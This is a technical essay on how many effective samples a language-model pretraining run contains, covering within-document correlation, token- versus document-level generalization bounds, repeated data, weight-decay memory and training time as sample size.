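No language model reproduces the distribution of web text exactly. At the best available weights, the average score over the whole distribution is still zero, but it can be nonzero in a particular context. Suppose a model slightly underestimates the probability of technical terms in medical documents. The technical terms in such a document then pull the weights in similar directions, so their scores are positively correlated. The design effect therefore applies again, with ρ now the correlation between the scores of two tokens in the same document.

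Even tiny correlations matter if they persist. If any two scores in a sequence of 10^4 tokens have a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 101, and 10^13 tokens carry as much information as 10^11 independent ones. Stronger correlations matter less if they fade quickly. A correlation that starts near 0.1 and halves every ten tokens gives a design effect of only about 3.8. The reduction in effective sample size therefore comes mostly from errors that a model repeats through a whole document, not from the dependence between neighbouring words.

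The posterior does not correct for this. It still multiplies the loss by 10^13, which makes it narrower than the data justify. To match its width to the real sampling error, a statistician could divide the multiplier by the design effect, which is the same as choosing an inverse temperature β below one. The correlations also widen the random gap in total loss between two solutions with equal average loss. That gap was about three million nats when the reference run's tokens were independent. If the differences in loss had a correlation of 0.01 within sequences, it would typically be about 32 million nats, as much as a difference of a million in λ would make.

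*Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (2026) examines an extreme case, an artificial task in which each sequence repeats one randomly chosen symbol and the model has to learn that each symbol follows itself. A sequence of 64 tokens supplies 64 loss terms but only one random draw, and in the simple model used for the test, the 64 terms contribute copies of the same gradient. The largest run had 41 million token positions and a vocabulary of 131,072 symbols, so each symbol filled about 300 positions on average but came from only about five independent draws. The martingale argument doesn't apply until the weights predict correctly, and before then the model makes the same mistake at all 64 positions.

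### Guarantees that count documents

Research on generalization bounds faced the choice between documents and tokens directly. A generalization bound is a guarantee, which holds with high probability, that a model's average loss on new data exceeds its training loss by no more than a certain amount. In its simplest form, for n independent samples, the permitted excess is

Δ √( (C + log 1/δ) / 2n )

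where Δ is the range of possible losses on one sample, C is the size of the compressed model in nats, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Like the free energy, the bound sets the complexity of a solution against the number of samples. Researchers call a bound vacuous if it is no better than the loss from guessing uniformly over the vocabulary.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, produced the first such bounds for pretrained language models. Because tokens are correlated, they took whole documents as the samples, with the loss averaged over each document. This made the sample size small, so they had to compress the models drastically. They trained each network from a random starting point using low-rank updates confined to a small random subspace, so a random seed and a short list of numbers could describe the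 whole network.

Their bound for a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters was 12.12 bits per token (one bit is 0.69 nats), against 15.62 for uniform guessing. For larger models, up to 849 million parameters, the bounds were about 12 bits. But the compressed model had a loss of 10.53 bits on held-out text, compared with 4.35 for the same network trained normally, and its output was often ungrammatical. The bound for the normally trained network was 70.76 bits, which is vacuous.

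Fixed-length sequences could also count as the samples, but sequences cut from the same document are not independent draws from the process that generates text. One can still sample sequences independently from a finished dataset, but any statistical guarantee then applies only to that dataset. The way developers build sequences is another reason not to treat them as a natural unit. According to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind prepared the training data for its model Gopher by cropping up to about 30,000 bytes from each chosen document, joining ten such crops, and cutting the result into sequences of 2,048 tokens. One sequence could contain several short documents, and a long document could run across several sequences.

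### Guarantees that count tokens

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, then replaced the number of documents with the number of tokens. They also used a martingale, but a different one from the martingale of scores. Each of its terms is a fixed model's loss on a token minus the expected loss given the preceding text, where the expectation is over the real distribution of next tokens. This difference has mean zero in every context, whether or not the model's predictions are accurate. Azuma's inequality, a standard result on martingales, shows that sums of such terms stay as close to zero as sums of independent terms with the same range. The rest of the proof extends the guarantee to all possible models at once, loosening the bound for each model by an amount that depends on its compressed size.

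With n in the billions or trillions, compression could be much milder. Publicly available models were compressed by rounding their weights to a few bits each, without changing how they were trained.

| Samples | Model | Bound (bits per token) | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | GPT-2, 124 million parameters, trained in compressed form | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| Documents | GPT-2, 124 million, trained normally | 70.76 | 15.62 |
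| 9 billion tokens | GPT-2, 124 million, trained normally | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| 9 billion tokens | GPT-2, 774 million, trained normally | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| 1.2 trillion tokens | LLaMA2, 7 billion | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| 1.2 trillion tokens | LLaMA2, 70 billion | 6.39 | 14.97 |

Because the complexity term still accounts for much of the total, the bounds remain loose and get worse as models grow, even though larger models predict text better.

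Counting tokens gives a weaker guarantee. The token-level bound limits the expected loss when the next token is drawn again in the contexts that occurred in the training data, but it does not cover new contexts. The loss on a token is the expected loss in that context plus the deviation of the actual loss from that expectation. The deviations average out over 10^13 tokens. But the expected losses tend to be similar throughout a document, since legal boilerplate is easy to predict from start to finish and poetry is hard. The theorem does not address how well these expected losses represent new text, which depends on how many different documents the sample contains.

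Lotfi and colleagues reply that the next token is usually uncertain even in a familiar context, especially at the start of a sentence, so a good bound still requires real generalization. They also estimated the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. But this result rests on four models from one family, for which almost any measure of quality would rise with size. A comparison with Markov chains, which predict the next token from the last few, is more convincing. The bounds for Markov chains were never better than 10.5 bits and rose to 22.4 with four previous tokens. The GPT-2 bound was 7.6 bits, so it must reflect more than short-range patterns.

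In medical statistics, the unit of analysis has to match the claim. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the example of 600 short stretches of brain recording from 30 people. For a claim about people the model has never seen, the sample size is 30. By the same reasoning, the unit can be the token for a guarantee about new continuations of old contexts, but it has to be something closer to the document for a guarantee about new documents.

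Later work has improved the token-level bounds without removing this limit. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) replaces Azuma's inequality with one that accounts for how much the loss varies. The leading term in the bound is then proportional to the model's compressed size per token, rather than to the square root of that ratio. The paper tests the bound on Pythia models at checkpoints with about one parameter for every 20 tokens, close to the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed computing budget. Unlike the earlier token-level bounds, these improved as the models grew. In the paper's worked example, with weights stored in three bits each, the permitted gap is about 1.8 nats per token, compared with a training loss of around 2 nats.

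The reference run also has one parameter for every 20 tokens, so this example applies to it almost unchanged. Counting sequences instead gives 500 parameters per sample. With the simpler square-root formula, two-bit weights and a loss range of 11.5 nats, the permitted excess is about 2.1 nats if the samples are tokens and over 200 nats if they are sequences. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their result covers only the token-wise gap, and that the step to whole sequences "remains to be more fully understood."

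*Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran, September 2026) gives a bound that does cover new text, but with a smaller sample size. It applies to independent sequences from a process with limited memory, and does not assume that the model can represent that process. The bound divides the total number of tokens by a factor that grows with the mixing time, which is roughly the number of tokens until the starting point has little effect on what comes next. If that factor were 100, the reference run's 10^13 tokens would count as 10^11.

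The text of a real document may stay correlated with its beginning throughout, since a medical article is usually still about medicine at the end. The mixing time would then be about as long as the document, and the effective sample size would fall towards the number of documents. In one paper's experiments on short children's stories, a longer context reduced the loss on both training and test text, but usually reduced the training loss more. This fits the paper's theory, in which a longer context makes each loss term depend on more of the same correlated text.

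*Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) suggests that researchers cannot read the effective count from scaling laws, the smooth curves that relate a model's loss to the amount of training data. In its theory, dependence between sequences replaces n with a smaller effective number but leaves the exponent of the power law unchanged. If the effective number is a fixed fraction of n, the curve shifts without changing slope, so researchers cannot determine the fraction from the slope they measure.

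### The reference run

By the chain rule, the text in the reference run can supply at most 10^13 samples. The actual count depends on the correlation ρ between the scores of tokens in the same sequence. None of these works measures ρ for a large language model, so the table uses a range of values. It treats each sequence of 10^4 tokens as one document, and the last column shows how much lower a solution's loss must be to make up for an extra complexity of Δλ = 10^6.

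| Correlation ρ within a sequence | Effective number of tokens | Saving needed per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^13 | 0.000003 |
| 0.0001 | 5 × 10^12 | 0.000006 |
| 0.001 | 9 × 10^11 | 0.00003 |
| 0.01 | 10^11 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 10^10 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 10^9 | 0.02 |

Very high correlations are implausible for text as a whole, because they would mean that a model learns nothing new from the second half of a document. An effective sample size between 10^11 and 10^13 seems more reasonable, but this is a guess. Real documents are often shorter than 10^4 tokens, which raises the effective sample size for a given ρ, while duplicates and near-identical pages lower it.

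The correlation can also differ between pairs of solutions. The 10,000 failures of the shortcut in the earlier example add 50,000 nats to its loss, and its simplicity offsets only 29,900 of them. If the failures occur in separate documents, another sample of the same size would contain almost the same number of them, and the shortcut would lose again. But if they all occur in ten documents, with 1,000 failures in each, another sample could contain five such documents or fifteen. About 7% of samples would contain five or fewer, and in those the shortcut would win. The ordinary posterior assigns the shortcut the same loss in both cases, although the evidence against it is much weaker in the second.

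Many behaviours that matter for alignment are rare, and rare behaviours are often concentrated in a few documents. The number of independent observations of them may therefore be tiny, even if the effective sample size of the whole run is trillions of tokens. When solutions differ in ways that show up throughout the data, however, dependence within documents cannot reduce N_eff below the number of documents, so it could not by itself bring N_eff down to 10^6, the number of optimizer steps.

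## Repeated data, changing mixtures and forgetting

A token may count for less than a full sample for reasons other than dependence within documents. Developers repeat scarce text and change the data mixture partway through a run, and the model may forget some of what it learned from early data. A Bayesian learner and gradient descent respond differently to these conditions, and the differences provide some evidence about N_eff.

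### Reading the same text twice

When a Bayesian learner rereads a text that it identifies as a copy, the copy has probability one and leaves the posterior unchanged. If the learner instead treats the copy as new text, it counts the loss on every token twice. The posterior is then proportional to φ(w) exp(−2n L_n(w)), which is the tempered posterior with β = 2. K readings treated this way give β = K.

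When a model makes K passes over n tokens, the multiplier of the loss rises to Kn, but the text still contains only n independent draws, so the learner becomes overconfident. Suppose the reference run made two passes over 5 × 10^12 tokens instead of one pass over 10^13. With the one-nat differences assumed earlier, the random gap in total loss between two solutions of equal average loss would be 4.5 million nats instead of 3.2 million.

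Gradient descent does gain from a second pass. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters and fitted a formula for the number of fresh tokens N′ that would give the same loss in one pass as K passes over N tokens:

N′ = (1 + R*(1 − e^(−(K−1)/R*))) N

The derivation assumes that each pass is worth a fixed fraction 1 − δ of the one before, so the total is a geometric series, N(1 + (1 − δ) + (1 − δ)² + …), which the exponential approximates when δ is small. The constant R* equals (1 − δ)/δ, and the fit gave 15.4, so each pass is worth about 6% less than the previous one. N′ is about 3.7N for four passes and 10.6N for sixteen, and it cannot exceed 16.4N.

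A comparison supports the formula for small K. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens had a final validation loss only 0.5% higher than the same model after one pass over 178 billion. The formula is less reliable at large K. It assumes that extra passes can be useless but not harmful, so Muennighoff and colleagues excluded the runs they had identified as getting worse from the fit.

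### Why repetition helps gradient descent

In this formula, K passes are worth the same multiple of N for small and large datasets. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2026) disputed this in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*. They defined the effective reuse rate E(K, N) as the factor by which a dataset would have to grow for one pass to match K passes, with the learning rate tuned in both cases. They derived E for linear regression trained by stochastic gradient descent on randomly ordered examples.

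In the main case, where the loss curves upwards in every direction, E is close to K as long as K is much smaller than log N. When K is much larger than log N, E levels off at a constant times log N, and the constant depends on how uneven the curvature is. A larger dataset can therefore be repeated more times before further passes stop helping.

The proof also explains why repeating data helps. With a constant learning rate, a single pass over N samples leaves an excess loss proportional to (log N)/N, while the best possible fit to the same samples leaves one proportional to 1/N. Further passes recover information that the first pass missed until they close this gap, and the ceiling on E measures how much it missed. If the curvature is equal in all directions, the ceiling is (log N)/4, or about 7.5 at N = 10^13. With a suitably decaying learning rate, the excess loss after a single pass is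 within a constant factor of the best possible, so the ceiling no longer grows with N.

Yan and colleagues tested the prediction on a language model with 0.3 billion parameters, using datasets of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens and up to 100 passes over each. E roughly followed K for about five passes, falling to 0.75K after 4.8 passes over 0.5 billion tokens and after 5.8 passes over 2 billion. Under the 2023 formula, E falls to 0.75K after about 11 passes, whatever the size of the dataset. Part of the difference may come from the learning rate, which Yan and colleagues held constant in these runs to match their theory. In their fitted trend, the number of passes before E falls to 0.75K rises by 1.8 for every tenfold increase in data. The trend is a poor guide to 10^13 tokens because their datasets span only a tenfold range.

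Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of each size for a single pass on several amounts of fresh text. They then found how much fresh text gave the same loss as each run on repeated data, without using fitted formulas. A token in a second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of a fresh token after about 2.7(D/P)^0.24 passes, where D is the total number of tokens processed and P is the number of parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is about 5.5 passes.

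These measurements suggest an upper limit on N_eff for a single pass. If a repeated token is worth half a fresh one on average, 5.5 passes over U tokens give the same loss as one pass over about 3.3U. If a Bayesian learner would also predict new text at least as well from U tokens as gradient descent does by repeating them, it would need at most U tokens to match that single pass. N_eff would then be at most about 30% of the tokens in the pass, or about 3 × 10^12 for the reference run.

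This argument relies on a good prior and on models with at most 361 million parameters. It also matches the two learners by their loss on new text, which may not give the same N_eff as matching them by which solutions they prefer. But a second pass over the same text clearly helps, so gradient descent doesn't extract everything in one pass.

### When repetition does harm

Chai and Xiong could compare some of their repeated runs with a single pass over the same text, and about a quarter of those runs ended with a higher loss than the single pass. No formula that discounts repeated tokens can describe this, because the discount would have to be more than 100%. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore counted repeated tokens as fresh and added a separate penalty for overfitting. In its simplest version, the penalty is proportional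 to (K − 1)P/U, the number of extra passes times the number of parameters per unique token. Even with a single fitted constant, this version predicted the earlier study's runs better than the 2023 formula did.

Chai and Xiong compared repeated text with an equal amount of fresh text and found nearly the same rule. The excess loss was about 0.02 z^1.07 bits per byte, where z is again (K − 1)P/U. If the reference run made four passes over 2.5 × 10^12 tokens, z would be 0.6 and the excess loss about 0.012 bits per byte, or about 0.03 nats per token at a typical four bytes per token.

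Scaling-law research treats the increase in loss from repeating data as nearly negligible. But in the free-energy comparison, if every token of the reference run counts, a solution with an extra complexity of a million needs to lower the loss by only 3 × 10^-6 nats per token to make up for that complexity. Repetition raises the loss by ten thousand times that amount, so repeated text can be nearly as good as fresh text for the overall loss and still change which of two solutions training favors.

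Model size affects the value of a repeated token, which makes N_eff harder to estimate from the data alone. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that texts with the same meaning, such as translations, act increasingly like exact duplicates as models become more capable. The similarity of two texts' gradients depends on shared tokens in small models and on shared meaning in larger ones. A corpus may therefore contain fewer independent samples for a large model than for a small one. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that a scaling law fits repeated data much better if it lets model size and data size interact.

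Rephrasing is a common way to get more out of scarce text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted the value of repeated and paraphrased tokens for models of 14 to 600 million parameters. It found that this value depends on model size, tokens per parameter and the amount of derived text, and levels off as that amount grows. In Chai and Xiong's runs, a repeated token was worth more when the model had more tokens per parameter, whereas they say the fitted law implies the opposite. They argue that where the loss curve is flat, an error of a few thousandths of a bit in a fitted law can greatly change the inferred number of fresh tokens. The same problem affects any estimate of N_eff made by matching losses.

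They also tried splitting the same text into different tokens on each pass, which adds no information. This lowered the loss by 0.154 bits per byte after 16 passes but raised it by 0.010 after four.

### Duplicates in a mostly fresh run

Many runs repeat only a small part of their data, sometimes by accident. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) showed that repeating a small fraction of the data can severely damage a model at certain repeat counts. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, studied this with current training budgets. They drew 90% of the tokens from documents that appeared once and 10% from a smaller pool, which they repeated anywhere from a few times to thousands of times.

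The loss was highest at an intermediate number of repeats, about 155 for a model with 344 million parameters. At its worst, that model only matched a clean run with 67% of the computing budget. On the scaling curve fitted by Chudnovsky and colleagues, a clean run with that budget has 18% fewer tokens and 18% fewer parameters. If the repeated tokens had merely been worthless, the effect should have been equivalent to losing about 10% of the tokens and no parameters. The 67% figure depends on a curve with three constants fitted to six runs, and Chudnovsky and colleagues regard the peak at intermediate repeats as the more robust finding.

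The free-energy formula suggests a reason why repeats can make a model worse. Suppose a model predicts a 1,000-token document with an average loss of 2 nats per token, and memorising the document raises λ by 1,000. In the reference run, this adds 29,900 nats of complexity. Memorising a document that appears once reduces the total loss by at most 2,000 nats, so the free energy is lower without memorising it. If a learner treats each copy as fresh evidence, the reduction is 2,000 nats per copy, and memorising lowers the free energy from the fifteenth copy onwards. The network then uses some of its parameters to store text instead of learning general patterns. Chudnovsky and colleagues found a similar trade-off between memorising and generalising in a linear regression with duplicated samples, which reproduces the peak without a neural network.

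### Sources with a small share of the data

In a mixture of sources, a mechanism may be useful on only one of them. If source k supplies a share π_k of the tokens and the mechanism saves δ_k nats on each of those tokens, the saving averaged over the run is π_k δ_k. With every token counted, the mechanism wins if

π_k N δ_k > Δλ log(π_k N)

so its sample size is π_k N. The smaller number belongs inside the logarithm too. A setting that does worse by ε on source k raises the average loss by only π_k ε. The settings that still matter to the posterior are within about 1/N of the minimum in average loss, which means within 1/(π_k N) on the source itself.

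Suppose a source contributes 10^7 tokens, one millionth of the reference run, or about ten tokens per step. A mechanism that helps only on this source and has an extra complexity of Δλ = 100 must save 100 × 16.1/10^7, or about 1.6 × 10^-4 nats, on each of those tokens. A mechanism of the same complexity that helps on all text needs to save only 3 × 10^-10 nats per token.

| Share of the run | Tokens | Sequences | Saving needed on those tokens (nats) |
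|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10^13 | 10^9 | 3 × 10^-10 |
| One hundredth | 10^11 | 10^7 | 2.5 × 10^-8 |
| One ten-thousandth | 10^9 | 10^5 | 2 × 10^-6 |
| One millionth | 10^7 | 1,000 | 1.6 × 10^-4 |
| One hundred-millionth | 10^5 | 10 | 0.012 |

These savings are minimums, because dependence within documents reduces the effective sample size further. If the scores of tokens in the same sequence have a correlation of 0.01, the 10^7 tokens are equivalent to about 10^5 independent tokens, and the mechanism must save about 0.012 nats per token. If each of the 1,000 sequences counted as a single sample, the required saving would be 0.7 nats per token.

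Developers often increase the share of scarce, high-quality sources by repeating them, and π_k N counts every repeat. Suppose a source has 10^9 unique tokens and makes up 1% of the mixture. A test run of 10^10 tokens draws 10^8 tokens from it and repeats none, but a reference run of 10^13 tokens draws 10^11 and uses each token 100 times. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) gives this as a reason why the best mixture in small experiments is often not the best in full-size runs. Matching the full-size run's number of repeats in the small experiment corrected the predictions across model sizes and datasets.

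The harm from repetition also varies by source. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that repeated mathematical text could largely replace the same amount of unique mathematical text. Repeating Wikipedia text twice raised the loss slightly, and heavier repetition raised it substantially. When Chai and Xiong trained a small model separately on seven sources, 16 passes over code left the loss 0.16 bits per byte above its minimum, while 16 passes over books did not raise it. Repetition did more harm on sources with more predictable tokens. So no single conversion from repeated to fresh tokens fits a whole mixture.

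### The order of the data

A Bayesian posterior does not depend on the order of its data, because it multiplies the prior by the probability of each observation, and the product is the same in any order. If the mixture changes during a run, the total loss is still the sum over all tokens, so the posterior is close to what it would have been if every token had come from the run's average mixture. The Bayesian theory therefore needs only a small correction, and the simplest is to define L and λ by the average mixture.

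Developers choose the order deliberately. The late-stage mixtures in the Soofi S, Apple and Nvidia runs supplied about 25%, 14% and 11% of the tokens, respectively. Lovelace and colleagues describe extra weight for curated text and mid-training on specialised corpora as part of a general response to scarce data. If training computed a Bayesian posterior, developers could place the specialised text anywhere in the run and get the same result. Placing it last makes sense if recent tokens have more influence on the final network.

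Chai and Xiong tested the effect of order by training models of 59 to 511 million parameters on the same billion tokens, with the same number of repeats, in three orders. The first went through the whole dataset repeatedly, the second did the same but shuffled the blocks of data on each pass, and the third repeated each block many times before moving on to the next. Shuffling the blocks changed the loss by less than 0.01 bits per byte, while repeating each block in a row raised it by up to 0.46 bits per byte, or about 1.3 nats per token. A Bayesian posterior would be the same for all three orders.

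Forgetting is one explanation. In ordinary repeated training, a model predicts text it has trained on better than new text. This gap nearly disappeared when each block was repeated in a row, as it would if the network had forgotten most details of the earlier blocks by the end. But many consecutive repeats also let a network overfit each block in turn, and the experiment doesn't separate this from forgetting. The small effect of shuffling suggests that ignoring order is a reasonable approximation when every part of a run has much the same mixture.

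### The memory set by weight decay

The standard training recipe for language models includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In AdamW, the usual optimizer, a step changes the weights from w to

(1 − ηγ) w − η u

where η is the learning rate, γ is the weight decay coefficient and u is the update that the optimizer computes from recent gradients. Each earlier update therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηγ at every later step. The weights are an exponential moving average of the quantities −u/γ, and an update falls to 1/e of its original size after 1/(ηγ) steps. Multiplying by the tokens per step gives a memory of

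B/(ηγ) tokens

With η = 10^-4 and γ = 0.1, the reference run has a memory of 10^5 steps, or 10^12 tokens, which is one tenth of the run. If N_eff were equal to this memory, a solution with an extra complexity of a million would have to lower the loss by 2.8 × 10^-5 nats per token, about nine times the reduction needed if every token counted.

*Power Lines* (2025), a study of how to set weight decay and batch size, expressed this memory as a fraction of the run. The fraction that gave the lowest loss followed a power law, 1.084 × (tokens per parameter)^−0.527. At one token per parameter, the best memory is about as long as the whole run. At 20, as in the reference run, it is 22% of the run, or 2.2 × 10^12 tokens, which corresponds to a weight decay of about 0.045 at the same learning rate. At 1,000, the fit gives about 3%.

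The best memory length, in tokens, is close to the geometric mean of the number of training tokens and the number of parameters. Training the same model on a hundred times more data makes the best memory only about nine times longer. If memory does limit N_eff, N_eff in a well-tuned run grows roughly as the square root of the amount of data.

Learning rates usually fall during training, which changes how much influence each part of the run has. In the reference run, η could either stay constant at 10^-4 or fall linearly from 10^-4 to zero. If the updates u are of similar size throughout, we can calculate the final part's share of the total weight on past updates for each schedule.

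| Final part of the run | Share of the tokens | Share of the weight, constant learning rate | Share of the weight, falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 10% | 10% | 63% | 5% |
| Last 25% | 25% | 92% | 27% |
| Last 50% | 50% | 99% | 72% |

A falling learning rate makes the last updates small, so the most influential updates come about two thirds of the way through the run. The last quarter of the tokens then gets about a quarter of the total weight, as it would in a Bayesian posterior. Soofi S's learning rate was cut while its data mixture was changing, which limits how much the new text could displace what the model had already learned.

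The memory is a rough ceiling on N_eff because weight decay acts at every step, whereas a Bayesian prior acts once and its influence fades as data accumulate. With fixed settings, the balance between decay and data stops changing after a few memory lengths, and from then on new tokens replace old evidence instead of adding to it. This matters most for evidence that appears only early. If a source supplies 10^7 tokens in the first tenth of the reference run and nothing later renews what the network learned from them, then under a constant learning rate they end up with as much weight as about 800 recent tokens.

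The same reasoning applies to the earlier shortcut, whose 10,000 failures added 50,000 nats to its loss, enough for the intended behaviour to win. Suppose evidence fades at the same rate as the updates and the learning rate is constant, so that N_eff is 10^12 and the shortcut's simplicity gives it an advantage of 27,600 nats. If the failures are spread evenly over the run, they count for only 5,000 nats, and the shortcut wins. If they all occur in the last tenth, they count for 31,600 nats, and the intended behaviour wins. A Bayesian posterior gives the same answer in both cases.

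But N_eff need not equal the memory, because the weights average past updates, not past data. Each update depends on the weights at the time, and therefore on all the tokens before it. If the network learns a rule from early text and later text follows the same rule, later gradients preserve it, so the network can benefit from the early text long after its direct contribution has decayed.

N_eff can also be much smaller than the memory, because dependence within documents and noise from the learning rate and batch size reduce it. Networks may also forget without weight decay. Chai and Xiong trained without it, so the formula gives their runs an infinite memory, but the order of the data still changed the loss by more than a nat per token.

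Stronger weight decay makes repeated data less harmful. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising the coefficient from 0.1 to 1.0, which shortens the memory tenfold, reduced their overfitting penalty by about 70%. This would be expected if a shorter memory gave repeated tokens less influence. But weight decay also keeps the weights small, which can limit overfitting for other reasons, and changing the coefficient alters both the memory length and the size of the weights.

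## Optimizer steps and training time as the sample size

The argument for counting optimizer steps rather than tokens, sequences or documents starts from how networks change during training. A posterior moves from simple solutions to complex ones as n grows, and networks often acquire structure in a similar sequence of stages as they take more steps.

Hoogland and colleagues followed a language model with about three million parameters through such a sequence. In its first 900 steps, it learned which token tends to follow which. By step 6,500, it could predict common phrases of three or four tokens. Between steps 6,500 and 17,000, it built an induction circuit, a mechanism that continues a pattern from earlier in the same text. Hoogland and colleagues located the boundaries between stages by looking for plateaus in the measured λ.

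In a single pass with a constant batch size, the number of tokens is proportional to the number of steps, so a plot of stages against training time cannot show which one is the sample size n. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* takes n to be the number of trajectories that gradient descent has used so far. It predicts that regret will fall in sudden drops and that λ will rise at each one. The same prediction would follow from any definition of n that increases with the number of steps. Distinguishing between the candidates requires runs that reuse data or vary the batch size, or models simple enough to solve exactly.

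### Pentagons and hexagons in the posterior

The autoencoder study by Chen and colleagues is the most complete comparison of the two kinds of learning. An autoencoder is trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it. Theirs compresses six numbers into two. In each example only one of the six is nonzero, and its value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The network has two weights and a bias (a constant added to the output) for each input, which makes 18 parameters in total. The two weights for an input form an arrow in the plane, and in good solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon.

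In the pentagon solution, five arrows form the polygon and the network ignores the sixth input. In the hexagon solution, the network represents all six inputs. Rotating the whole arrangement never changes the output, which leaves 17 directions that can matter, so the hexagon has a λ of 8.5 (17/2). In the pentagon, the sixth arrow and its bias can also vary without changing the loss, which removes three more directions and gives a λ of 7. The losses are 0.06874 for the pentagon and 0.04819 for the hexagon.

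The crossover condition therefore has ΔL = 0.02055 and Δλ = 1.5, so that

n = (1.5 / 0.02055) log n ≈ 73 log n

and the solution is n ≈ 445. Chen and colleagues also included the prior, a bell curve of variance one around zero for each parameter. The hexagon needs larger weights, which such a prior makes less probable, and this costs it about 2.75 nats relative to the pentagon. With that term the crossover moves to 601.

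They then sampled the actual posterior at a range of sample sizes, with ten data sets at each size, and sorted the samples by shape. The dominant shape changed from pentagon to hexagon between n = 600 and n = 700. They warn against reading much into the results below n = 400, where the samples were harder to classify.

The agreement is impressive, but it depends on a factor of two in the loss. The study's probability model is proportional to exp(−½‖x − f‖²), where x is the input and f its reconstruction, so the negative log-likelihood is half the squared error. The listed losses, however, are the whole squared error, as a version of the model with five inputs shows. Its square solution reconstructs four inputs perfectly and ignores the fifth, which is active a fifth of the time and has a mean square of 1/3 when active. The full squared error is therefore 1/15, which matches the listed loss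 of 0.06667.

| Terms included | Crossover with the listed losses | Crossover with half those losses |
|---|---|---|
| Loss and λ | 445 | 1,010 |
| Loss, λ and the prior | 601 | 1,320 |

The study describes its sampler as using the probability model with the factor of one half. If so, the terms that the formula leaves out, even after counting the prior, must favour the hexagon by about six nats to put the crossover near 650, and the match with 601 is partly a coincidence. If the sampler used the whole squared error, the prediction was off by less than 15%. Chen and colleagues say that the constant terms are not well understood. The experiment, in which the data distribution was known exactly and the model had 18 parameters, is good evidence that the switch happens at a sample size of the predicted order, but it cannot confirm the prediction to within a factor of two.

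### Gradient descent on the same model

Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 examples and trained on them in batches of 20 for 4,500 epochs, or 225,000 steps. Each run began near a square solution. With fewer than ten of the 30 random seeds, the loss dropped suddenly from one plateau to another, and the measured λ rose at each drop. Each plateau was at the level of a known polygon.

The network moved from simple solutions to complex ones during training, even though n, the number of examples in the data set, stayed at 1,000. Some quantity that grows with training must therefore play the role of n in the posterior. This is the best argument for treating training time as a sample size.

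The order of the transitions is a problem for this idea. Training never took the network from the pentagon to the hexagon, but it sometimes took it from the pentagon to a variant that always outputs a small constant for the ignored input. The variant has the same λ as the hexagon, but its loss of 0.06180 is a much smaller improvement on the pentagon's. With the listed losses, the formula puts the crossover from pentagon to variant at about n = 1,600, long after the hexagon has overtaken both. If training time corresponded to a growing n, the network should have become a hexagon after n passed 600, before n reached 1,600.

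Chen and colleagues explain that a posterior can shift its weight between distant regions, while gradient descent has to move from one to the other and may meet a barrier of high loss. Sampling the posterior became difficult for a similar reason. At n = 4,000, most of their sampling chains rarely left the shape they started in.

The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis holds that whenever training moves a network from one region to another, the posterior makes the same shift at some n. It does not require training to make every transition that the posterior makes, and it does not predict the step at which a transition will occur. The observed transitions all lowered the loss and raised the measured λ, as the hypothesis requires, but in two cases the predicted crossover came at such a small n that the analysis was inconclusive. The hypothesis is also hard to refute at small n, because changing the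 prior there can delay or remove a Bayesian transition.

Results from larger models challenge the use of training time as n more directly. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters to solve regression problems from examples in its input. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, its measured λ fell but its performance on typical inputs kept improving. A solution with both lower loss and lower λ has lower free energy at every n, unless the constants outweigh these advantages. A posterior would have favoured that solution from the start, so no value of n explains why training reached it so late. The language model's λ also fell, between steps 6,500 and 8,500. Hoogland and colleagues say that current theories of network development don't account for such stages.

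### Whether one conversion from steps to n can exist

*Almost Bayesian* (2025) tries to connect training time directly to the learning coefficient. It models late training as diffusion through a porous landscape whose geometry the learning coefficient describes, and reports experiments that support this model. It leaves adaptive optimizers, the kind developers use to train language models, to later work.

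A simpler way to test the idea is to look for a rule that converts steps to n in a model where both sides can be calculated. Levine describes such a model, the deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn. With two matrices and inputs that are uncorrelated and of equal variance, training separates into independent modes. Each mode is one pattern linking inputs to outputs, and has a strength s. If a is the amount of the mode that the network has learned, then

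τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where t is training time and τ a constant that sets its scale. For plain gradient descent with small steps, t/τ is the learning rate times the number of steps. When a is small, it grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ, and it levels off as it approaches s. From a starting value a₀, the mode is half learned after

t = (τ/2s) log(s/a₀ − 1)

so the learning time is roughly proportional to (1/s) log(s/a₀).

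To find the Bayesian crossover, suppose the outputs carry random noise of variance one. A network without the mode then has a loss that is higher by s²/2, and the crossover condition gives

n = 2Δλ log n / s²

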